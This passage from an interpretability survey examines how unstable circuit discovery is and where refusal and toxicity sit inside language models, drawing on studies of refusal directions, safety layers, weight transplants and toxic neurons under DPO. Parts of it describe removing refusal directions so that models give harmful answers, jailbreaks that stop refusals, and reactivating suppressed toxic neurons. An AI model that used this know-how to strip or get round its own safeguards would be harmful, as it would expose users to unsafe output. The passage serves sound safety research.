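| How to corrupt the prompt | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold the circuit must reach | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Some methods of replacing a signal never use the corrupted prompt, so the full grid had 18,480 combinations. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit reached the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

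A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement giving its size class and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale's measure of instability is the flip rate, which is how often two randomly chosen analyses disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

$N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that led to statement $c$. If two of four analyses gave "early" and the other two gave "late", each statement would add 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6 to the sum, and the flip rate would be 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67.

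The flip rate was 0.7316. Of the 7,561 analyses, 47.9% placed the behaviour in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in the middle. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The evaluation metric influenced the stated location most, but fixing the metric lowered the flip rate only to 0.5939. Fixing the seed lowered the rate by less than 0.001.

For comparison, Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes. In the pooled data the random circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.6774. This is an artefact of size. A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 Small, so it always leads to the same statement. Comparing only circuits of equal size reverses the order:

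| Flip rate at equal circuit size | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer band and size class | 0.2746 | 0.4230 |
| Layer band only | 0.2706 | 0.3822 |

The searches therefore give some real information about location, but two analysts whose circuits were the same size would still disagree about the layer band 27% of the time.

Even that figure is too favourable, because it includes discovered circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges. These make up over a third of the total, and all led to one statement, so they could never flip. For the smaller sizes alone, Mahale's figures work out at about 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones.

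The study covers one small model and one task. The threshold rule also rejected 78% of the analyses that used one metric and almost none of those that used another, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the remaining results. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits that may do the same job

Circuits can differ in structure and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only requires copying an earlier token. They varied the tokens' frequency but kept the task the same. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99%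 of the circuits' performance. They conclude that a search picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. If that also holds for Mahale's circuits, the flip rate reflects which circuit each analysis happened to pick, and the mechanism may be the same throughout.

In reply, Mahale tests whether the circuits function alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but much of this agreement could be chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.0146, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another got right.

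This reply is weaker than it looks, because two circuits that each solve 95% of prompts and fail on unrelated ones would also have a kappa of about zero, although both perform the task. Many of Mahale's circuits also performed it badly. A third had only 10 edges, and accuracy fell as low as 51% at some sizes. Makou and colleagues tested interchangeability more directly by running each circuit on the other circuits' inputs, but they used a different task and only one search algorithm. It is still unclear whether Mahale's circuits share a mechanism. Either answer weakens a claim about layers, because if an early circuit and a late one can both perform the task, neither is the behaviour's only location.

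### Making the search more stable

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, February 2026) shows that repeated searches can agree closely. Its method runs an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and counts how often the search selects each component. In the image experiments, each example had a 60% chance of being left out of a subset. A component enters the circuit if the counts show, with high statistical confidence, that the search would include it more than 95% of the time. It stays out if the search would exclude it equally often. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the reported circuit.

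The vote comes with a guarantee. With deletion probability $p$ and voting threshold $\tau$, the decisions that are not abstentions stay the same after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives 1.17, which rounds down to one edit. On GPT-2 Small, the guarantee reached 59 edits because Anani and colleagues deleted 99% of the 100 prompts, leaving an average of one per search.

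They repeated the procedure 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet classes. The overlap between runs averaged 0.973 and stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. For GPT-2 Small, they measured the circuits' size and accuracy but not their overlap between runs. The repetitions also kept the same examples and changed only the random deletions, which is a milder test than the resampling that produced 0.561 in the work of Méloux and colleagues. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so another metric or way of corrupting prompts could produce a different circuit that is just as stable.

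Partial remedies exist for language models too. When Wu and colleagues changed how the search scores edges, the overlap between samples of 1,000 prompts was at least as high as with the standard method. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, keeps only the edges that survive all of several pruning settings. Under nine settings chosen to prune different parts of the graph, the average overlap was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. But patching the components that the surviving edges led to shifted the output 57% as far as patching every candidate did, compared with 20% for an equal number of random components.

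### The within-model baseline

A difference in measured location between two models should count as a change of location only if it exceeds the spread found within one model. If a researcher used the same method on both models, that spread comes from repeating the method with new prompts and seeds. If the methods differ, the spread must also include the variation between methods.

In the following invented example, a researcher looks for the layer where patching restores the most refusal. Models A, B and C each have 32 layers, and each row gives the peak layer for each of five prompt samples.

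| Model and corruption | Peak layers | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, swapped words | 12, 13, 14, 14, 15 | 14 | 3 |
| A, added noise | 19, 19, 20, 20, 21 | 20 | 2 |
| B, swapped words | 14, 15, 15, 16, 17 | 15 | 3 |
| C, swapped words | 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 | 21 | 3 |

With swapped words, B's median is one layer above A's. Samples from A alone differ by up to three layers, so this does not count as a change. C's median is seven layers above A's, which does count. If the only published result for A used noise, B would seem to have moved five layers earlier and C would seem to match A, and both conclusions would be wrong. A's own peak ranges from layer 12 to layer 21 across the two methods, a spread of nine, so neither of these comparisons can establish a change. A difference smaller than the spread doesn't show that the location stayed the same either, because the experiment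 may be too imprecise to detect a move.

The rule also applies to overlap between circuits, where a lower number means a larger difference. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap between repeated searches of 0.42 within Llama-3.2-1B and 0.33 within its Instruct version. If circuits from the two models overlapped by 0.35, that would not be evidence that post-training had moved anything, because repeated searches on one model differ about as much. On subject-verb agreement, the averages within each model were 0.66 and 0.69, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11. An overlap of 0.35 between the models on that task would count as a change, provided the circuits reproduced the models' behaviour.

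## Refusal across model families and sizes

Later work has tested two early claims about refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported a single refusal direction in 2024, and *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reported a band of middle layers in 2025. Both papers cover several model families, so their results can be compared to see whether refusal stays in the same layers from one model to the next.

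### The founding claims

The 13 models in the 2024 paper come from five families. Arditi and colleagues chose a direction for each model but excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction found there might only block the words that open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and they wanted a more abstract one.

*Safety Layers* found its bands in two stages, described in detail by Li, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* The first stage compares the last token's vectors for pairs of queries. In early layers, a normal and a harmful query are about as similar as two normal ones. In later layers, a gap between the two kinds of pair widens and then levels off, and the layers where it widens give a rough band. The second stage adjusts the edges of the band by scaling the weights inside it and counting how many of 731 harmless but alarming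 queries the model refuses. These are queries of the same kind as "How to kill a Python process?" The band is extended one layer at a time until adding another layer starts to weaken the effect.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer that gave the refusal direction | Relative depth | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 15 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 17 | 0.53 | – | – |
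| Qwen 14B | 40 | 23 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 62 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Yi 6B | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 37 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 21 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
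| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 25 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | – | – | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

In Gemma 2B and Llama-3 8B, the layer that gave the direction falls inside the band. This supports both methods only mildly, because the Gemma band covers a third of the model's layers.

Size matters more than the claim of "one direction per model" suggests. In the ten models with up to 34 billion parameters, the direction came from a relative depth between 0.38 and 0.65. The three models with 70 billion or more all fall outside that range, two earlier and one later. Scaling up the layer from the 7B or 8B model of the same family would give layer 30 in Llama-3 70B (the chosen layer was 25), layer 35 in Llama-2 70B (21) and layer 42 or 43 in Qwen 72B (62). Layer 62 in Qwen 72B is one below the highest layer the selection rule allowed, so a deeper direction might have been chosen without the rule.

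There is no baseline for judging these differences, because the selection produced one layer per model without measuring how much that layer would vary across repeated samples of prompts. Several neighbouring layers may also have scored almost as well. Llama-3 70B is doubtful for the further reason that a direction had to make the model lean towards refusing harmless instructions to qualify, and the chosen direction only brought the odds of refusal to about even.

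### Reproducing the safety layers

Li and colleagues repeated both stages on the four models that *Safety Layers* had used. The first stage replicated, with the curves separating at nearly the same layers for the original harmful questions and for nine fresh samples. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same divergence across its aligned models. But this shows only that the difference is readable, and some of the divergence may reflect vocabulary.

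The second stage, which yields exact layers, did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, after checking that it agreed closely with a human. They kept the published lower edge of each band and searched for the upper edge with three sets of harmless queries, the original and two new ones. For Llama-3 8B, where the published edge is layer 12, the peaks came at layers 13, 16 and 28. Llama-2 7B had peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29. With the original queries, Gemma's curve was too smooth to show an edge. In Phi-3-mini, the original queries put the edge at roughly the last layer, and the two new sets gave no edge.

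Smaller units were no more stable. Li and colleagues ran each of three other published methods, which pick out individual weights or neurons, on ten sets of harmful prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the neurons found with all ten sets made up 58% of those found with at least one. Excluding neurons that also matter for ordinary queries lowered the figure to 19%. Ten-way overlap is a strict measure, because a neuron missed with just one set is not counted. The results still suggest that a list of "safety neurons" depends heavily on the prompts used to find it, even when the model stays the same.

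### Moving refusal from one model to another

Zong and colleagues avoid some of these problems by transplanting the weights themselves and then counting refusals. They used two pairs of models. The first pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, which has had safety training, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has not. Both have 28 layers. The second is the safety-trained saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers each. The harmful prompts came from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, and Zong and colleagues later added a larger set of 100 for the Qwen pair.

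| Weights transplanted | Qwen pair, refusals of 30 (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench) | Qwen pair, refusals of 100 | Llama pair, refusals of 30 (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
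| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

Transplanting MLP weights worked better than transplanting attention weights in every comparison, and the gap was wider in the larger set. This is the study's firmest result, but it lacks a matched control. MLPs hold several times as many weights as the attention parts in both architectures, so the MLP transplant also replaces much more of the model. In the Qwen pair, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

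The result about depth is weaker. When Zong and colleagues combined their four-layer MLP blocks, they always added next the block that raised the number of refusals most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches (two pairs, three collections). The refusals that each block produced alone show how close those contests were:

| Pair and prompts (30 each) | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 |
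|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six searches chose layers 8–11, but by narrow margins. In four they won by a single refusal, and in the other two they tied with other blocks and won on a tie-break that counted safe answers that were not refusals. Six identical choices would still be unlikely if every block were equally good, and layers 8–11 led again on the larger set, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20–23. So the block probably contributes more than most. But it does not account for most of the refusals, since all the MLPs together produced 61.

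The searches differed after the first block. The second block was layers 16–19 or 20–23 in the Qwen pair, and layers 12–15, 24–27 or 4–7 in the Llama pair. With the TwinPrompt prompts, the Llama hybrid gave 12 refusals when only layers 20–23 were missing and 21 once they were added. The search chose this block last, but it added more refusals than any other.

The results of the coarser transplants also differ between the pairs. In the Qwen pair, transplanting the second half of the model worked at least as well as transplanting the first half on every set of prompts, and nearly twice as well on the largest set. In the Llama pair, the first half produced almost all of the effect. The failure of the middle five layers in the Llama pair seems to count against layers 8–11, but only indirectly, because the middle five of 32 layers begin at about layer 13.

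These results also cannot distinguish agreement by layer number from agreement by relative depth, because the models in the two pairs have nearly the same number of layers. Layers 8–11 lie at a relative depth of 0.29–0.39 in the Qwen pair and 0.25–0.34 in the Llama pair. Testing a pair with 60 or 80 layers would distinguish the two.

### Removing the direction one layer at a time

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) tests more model families. An audio language model attaches a speech front end to an existing text model, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which of the two causes the system to refuse spoken requests. They recorded 588 harmful prompts as speech, paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, and computed a difference-in-means direction at various layers. They then removed the direction at a single layer and measured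 the refusal margin, which is the model's score for words that open a refusal minus its score for words that open a compliant answer.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the text model was responsible for refusal. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10. Removing the corresponding direction where the front end meets the text model lowered it by only 0.013, about as little as removing a random direction did. When Foo and Lee computed a direction from written prompts alone and removed it during spoken prompts, it had 99% of the effect.

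| Audio model | Layers in the text model | Layer reported | Relative depth | Change in refusal margin | Refusals that turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 16 | 0.57 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | −6.03 | 0% |

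These locations agree better in relative depth than those in the 2024 paper, although the text models come from three families. They are somewhat less precise than they appear, because Voxtral's effects form a broad plateau, and a denser search in Qwen2.5-Omni found the largest effect at layer 17 and about half that effect at layer 26. Foo and Lee tested only four layers of Audio Flamingo 3, and used the same 41 prompts to compute its direction and measure the effect. The harmless prompts also followed templates, unlike the harmful ones. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 7.10 to 1.79, though it stayed far above the effect at layer 8.

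The last column matters more for anyone who wants to reuse an intervention. The margin moved by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to three quarters of the prompts it had refused, while DeSTA2.5 gave none. Two models can therefore depend on the same relative depth for their first word and still write very different answers. Foo and Lee suggest that a higher starting margin may have protected some models.

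### One direction or several

That one direction can control refusal does not mean that only one can. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions with gradients and found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1\mathbf{r}_1+\lambda_2\mathbf{r}_2+\dots+\lambda_k\mathbf{r}_k,\qquad \lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k\ge 0,$$

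of a few basic directions $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_k$, and any direction inside it can mediate refusal. This bears on location because a layer chosen for one direction need not be the best layer for another.

Refusals of different kinds point in different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost at right angles (−0.06). Yet steering along any of the eleven produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, although some of the non-safety categories responded more gradually. The wording of the refusals changed most, from moral objections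 to confusion about what the user wanted.

The angle between two directions is weak evidence of whether they work separately. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used three methods to find a direction for refusing unanswerable questions in Qwen3-1.7B, and the resulting vectors were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the model's activations along any of them turned most invented answers into the opening words of a refusal, and about a third of those openings became complete refusals. Forcing the model to begin with such words, without changing its activations, also led to complete refusals about a third of the time. Directions that look distinct may therefore all act through the first few words. Kazei's probe for these refusals was most accurate at the last layer, in the part of the network that Arditi and colleagues had excluded to avoid finding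 directions of this kind.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into many components, few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal the system prompt at 100%. Removing the components tied to questions about the model itself cut refusals to reveal the system prompt to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

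The two sets of components also seemed to matter at different depths. The components for harmful content had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, while those for questions about the model had a small effect at all three. With 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the small effect could be noise. If the difference is real, which layer counts as "the refusal layer" of Gemma-2-9B depends on which refusals a researcher tests.

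*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides the closest thing to a common profile across families. Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt the model should refuse because it cannot know the answer, one it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. They compared the directions for the two kinds of refusal in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in a further-trained version of each model. In all six models the two directions were most alike at a relative depth between 0.25 and 0.50, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal emerged mainly in the upper layers.

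Son and colleagues add that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This restates the cosine similarity between the directions, since two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ always have a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ onto the line halfway between them. Even vectors at right angles would score 0.71. Their transfer test is more informative. A probe trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, so the two kinds overlap but are not interchangeable. The two directions agree best at a depth of 0.25–0.50, but whether the model refuses may be determined at a different depth.

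### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model has to recognize that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, and the two steps may happen in different places. *Minionese* summarizes Zhao et al. (2025), who found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens after the instruction. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing even though its activations still marked the request as harmful.

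Several of the disagreements about layers may come from confusing recognition of harmful prompts with refusal. The curves in *Safety Layers* compare harmful with normal queries, so they trace recognition, whereas the transplants count refusals. In Foo and Lee's results for Qwen2.5-Omni, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts was almost perfectly readable at layer 8, but removing it there lowered the refusal margin by only 0.10, about a seventieth of the effect at layer 16. A researcher using a probe would therefore have placed refusal in the first third of the model, while one removing directions would have placed it past the middle. Foo and Lee warn that even their removal test only shows where the margin depends on the direction, and the model may compute the refusal elsewhere.

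### More than one route to a refusal

Refusal also appears to have backup mechanisms, and some model families may have more of them than others. *There Is More to Refusal* found that erasing a safety direction suppressed most refusals in Gemma-2-9B, but Llama-3.1-8B continued to refuse more often. The paper attributes this to redundant paths in Llama. It may also have used a less effective direction for Llama, because it took the direction from fixed layers (15 and 16) without searching for the most effective one. Arditi and colleagues did search, and removing the direction they found at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3 8B suppressed refusal.

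Their own results indicate that Llama-2, an older model, can refuse without the refusal direction, at least when its instructions call for caution. After they removed the direction from Llama-2's weights, its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, still prevented most harmful answers at all three sizes. When they made the same change to Qwen, neither Qwen's default system prompt nor Llama-2's made much difference.

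Foo and Lee tested whether layers back each other up by removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the effect of layer 16 alone, though layer 8 alone had almost no effect. Later layers may compensate when one direction is removed but not when several are. But layer 15 alone has a large effect, which might also explain the drop.

The transplants suggest the opposite arrangement. In the Qwen pair, no single block of four layers produced more than 13 refusals out of 100, but six blocks together produced 64. This is closer to an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, than to an OR gate, which needs only one. The two findings are compatible because a finished model may have spare routes to refusal, each needing contributions from many layers.

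### How far the location carries

Researchers have applied most of these methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, which all have 32 layers, so it is possible to compare the effect of changing the method with the effect of changing the model.

| What the researchers located | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the best refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B | 12 | 0.38 |
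| Safety layers (*Safety Layers*) | Llama-3 8B | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Upper edge of the safety layers, repeated (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B | 13, 16, 28 | 0.41–0.88 |
| First block chosen for transplanting (Zong and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 |
| Largest effect of removing the direction at one layer (Foo and Lee) | Llama-3.1 inside DeSTA2.5 | 20 | 0.63 |

The last row uses spoken prompts, but DeSTA2.5's text model is an ordinary Llama with frozen weights. The locations run from 0.19 to 0.88, or to 0.63 without the failed reproduction. Arditi and colleagues used a single method and found locations from 0.26 to 0.78 across 13 models. Much of the apparent movement of refusal between families could therefore come from the choice of method, and comparing layers published in different papers cannot show whether refusal has moved.

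Refusal does not stay at the same layer number across models. Relative depth helps only in choosing where to start a search, roughly the middle third of models with up to 34 billion parameters, and it gave poor predictions for the three larger models. The profile of effects does not carry over reliably either, because the effects of the two halves of the network are reversed between the Qwen and Llama transplants. MLP weights mattered more than attention weights in both pairs, so the kind of component may carry over, but confirming this would require comparing equal numbers of weights in more than two pairs. None of these experiments traced the same algorithm through several model families.

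The effect of an intervention carries over most widely between models. All 13 models in the 2024 paper had a direction that controls refusal, and random directions had almost no effect in Foo and Lee's controls. The method for finding such a direction carries over, but researchers have to find the vector and its layer again in each model. The strength of the effect on finished answers ranged from large to nil.

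There is also much less evidence for larger models. Qwen 72B is the largest model in any of these experiments, and the studies from 2026 used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The models in the tables are all dense, which means every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer, so knowing the correct layer would not identify which of its MLPs carry the refusal.

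## Toxicity across model families and sizes

Researchers have located toxicity in individual MLP neurons that push a model towards offensive words. In separate work, researchers have located it in a single "toxic layer" by comparing refusals with answers to harmful requests. Researchers first tested each claim on one or two models, and later papers have tested each on a few more.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

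In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on 561,808 online comments with toxicity labels, using the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back from training. They then selected, from the model's 98,304 MLP neurons, the 128 whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. The leading neurons' value vectors make swear words, insults or sexual terms more likely. The top-ranked neuron is in layer 19 and the next three are in layers 12, 18 and 13, at relative depths from 0.50 to 0.79.

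Subtracting the top neuron's value vector from the residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. But the subtraction took place at the last layer and did not turn off the neuron itself, so the test gives little evidence about layer 19.

Next they trained the model with DPO. This method uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and minimizes

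$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratios of these probabilities affect the loss. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred continuation and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Lee, Bai and colleagues used GPT-2's own continuations of Wikipedia sentences as the preferred continuations, and produced the toxic, rejected ones by steering GPT-2 with their probe.

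DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons' activation fell, however. A neuron's activation is $m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual vector, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a fixed key vector and $f$ turns negative inputs into values near zero. After DPO, many tiny changes in earlier MLPs together shifted $\mathbf{x}$ away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses these neurons rather than removing them. When they reactivated some of the neurons in the trained model, toxicity returned to its original level.

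In the published version of their paper, Lee, Bai and colleagues add a second model, Llama 2 7B, and their account holds only partly there. The leading toxic neurons are in layers 19, 24 and 15 of 32 (relative depth 0.47 to 0.75), and DPO again did not remove them. But they did not find the shift from earlier layers. Neurons in Llama 2 have a gate, a second factor that can hold the activation near zero, and DPO reduced both factors. Reactivating the toxic neurons restored less than half of the toxicity that DPO had removed, whereas in GPT-2 it restored all of it.

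### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues measured what share of DPO's effect passes through these neurons. They used GPT-2 Medium again and added Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they trained a new probe, ran a new round of DPO, and classed the 256 neurons most similar to the probe as toxic. In GPT-2, the top-ranked neuron was number 770 in layer 19, the same one that Lee, Bai and colleagues had found.

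They patched each toxic neuron in the model before DPO to its average activation after DPO, left everything else unchanged, and scored the model's continuations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score by 0.008, compared with 0.255 for DPO itself, so the toxic neurons account for 3% of the reduction. Across the four models, the share ranged from 2.5% to 24%. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, removed the neurons instead of patching them and estimated the share at 31.8%.

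These neurons still matter more than their number suggests. Yang and colleagues describe them as fewer than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, but based on the models' dimensions, the set of 256 makes up from 0.06% (Llama and Mistral) to 0.26% (GPT-2). In every model, their share of the toxicity reduction is more than 20 times their share of the neurons. However, the paper reports no matched control with 256 random neurons, and changes as small as 0.006 in Gemma and 0.008 in Llama could be noise.

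The rest of the reduction comes from small shifts in the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with the probe, and either number can be negative. For example, a neuron with an alignment of −0.2 and an activation of −0.10 contributes +0.020. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution falls to +0.010, even though the neuron's value vector points away from the toxicity probe. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more.

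Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO and sorted them into four groups by the signs of their alignment and activation. Before DPO, two of the groups increased toxicity and the other two already reduced it. The percentages below are shares of DPO's reduction in toxicity, calculated from their toxicity scores.

| Model | Layer of the top toxic neuron (relative depth) | 256 toxic neurons patched | Groups that had added to toxicity patched | All four groups patched |
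|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 19 of 24 (0.79) | 23.9% | 98% | 121% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 of 26 (0.15) | 2.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 (0.69) | 16.5% | 63% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 of 32 (0.78) | 3.1% | 12% | 85% |

Patching all four groups reproduces most of DPO's effect or exceeds it. This is not very surprising, because the groups contain about half of all MLP neurons and exclude every neuron that DPO pushed towards toxicity. The models differ more clearly in the previous column. In GPT-2, weakening the neurons that had added to toxicity is nearly enough to reproduce DPO's effect, while in Llama most of the effect appears only after also patching the neurons that had already reduced it.

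The shares do not add up neatly, so they only roughly indicate each group's importance. In Mistral, patching the roughly 70,000 neurons that were both active and aligned with toxicity lowered the score by only 0.005, a tenth of the effect of patching the 256.

### How toxicity reduction spreads over the layers

The reduction also doesn't happen at a single depth. Yang and colleagues added up the changes within each layer and found almost no total change in the first ten layers. The total then rose towards the end of the network, though less in Gemma. They warn that this rise may partly come from their probe, which was trained on the last layer and so measures directions as that layer represents them. A probe trained on a middle layer could show a different pattern.

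The list of toxic neurons also depends on what counts as toxic. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from the leading toxic neurons, one each for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of all value vectors aligned with at least one of these directions and against another. A neuron can therefore promote one kind of toxicity while suppressing another, which a single probe does not show.

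An intervention that ignores location transferred better between models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down, whichever reduces toxicity. With the same settings, this method matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, though it made ordinary text somewhat worse. It still needs a new toxicity direction for each model.

The replication evidence for toxic neurons is very limited. It comes from these two projects, which share an author, Andrew Lee, and overlap on only one model, GPT-2 Medium. Together they cover five models with at most 8 billion parameters. No two are different sizes of the same design, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of family. The share explained by toxic neurons is lower in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, so it does not fall steadily with size. None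 of the five models dates from 2025 or 2026, and none is a mixture-of-experts model.

### The "toxic layer" in knowledge editing

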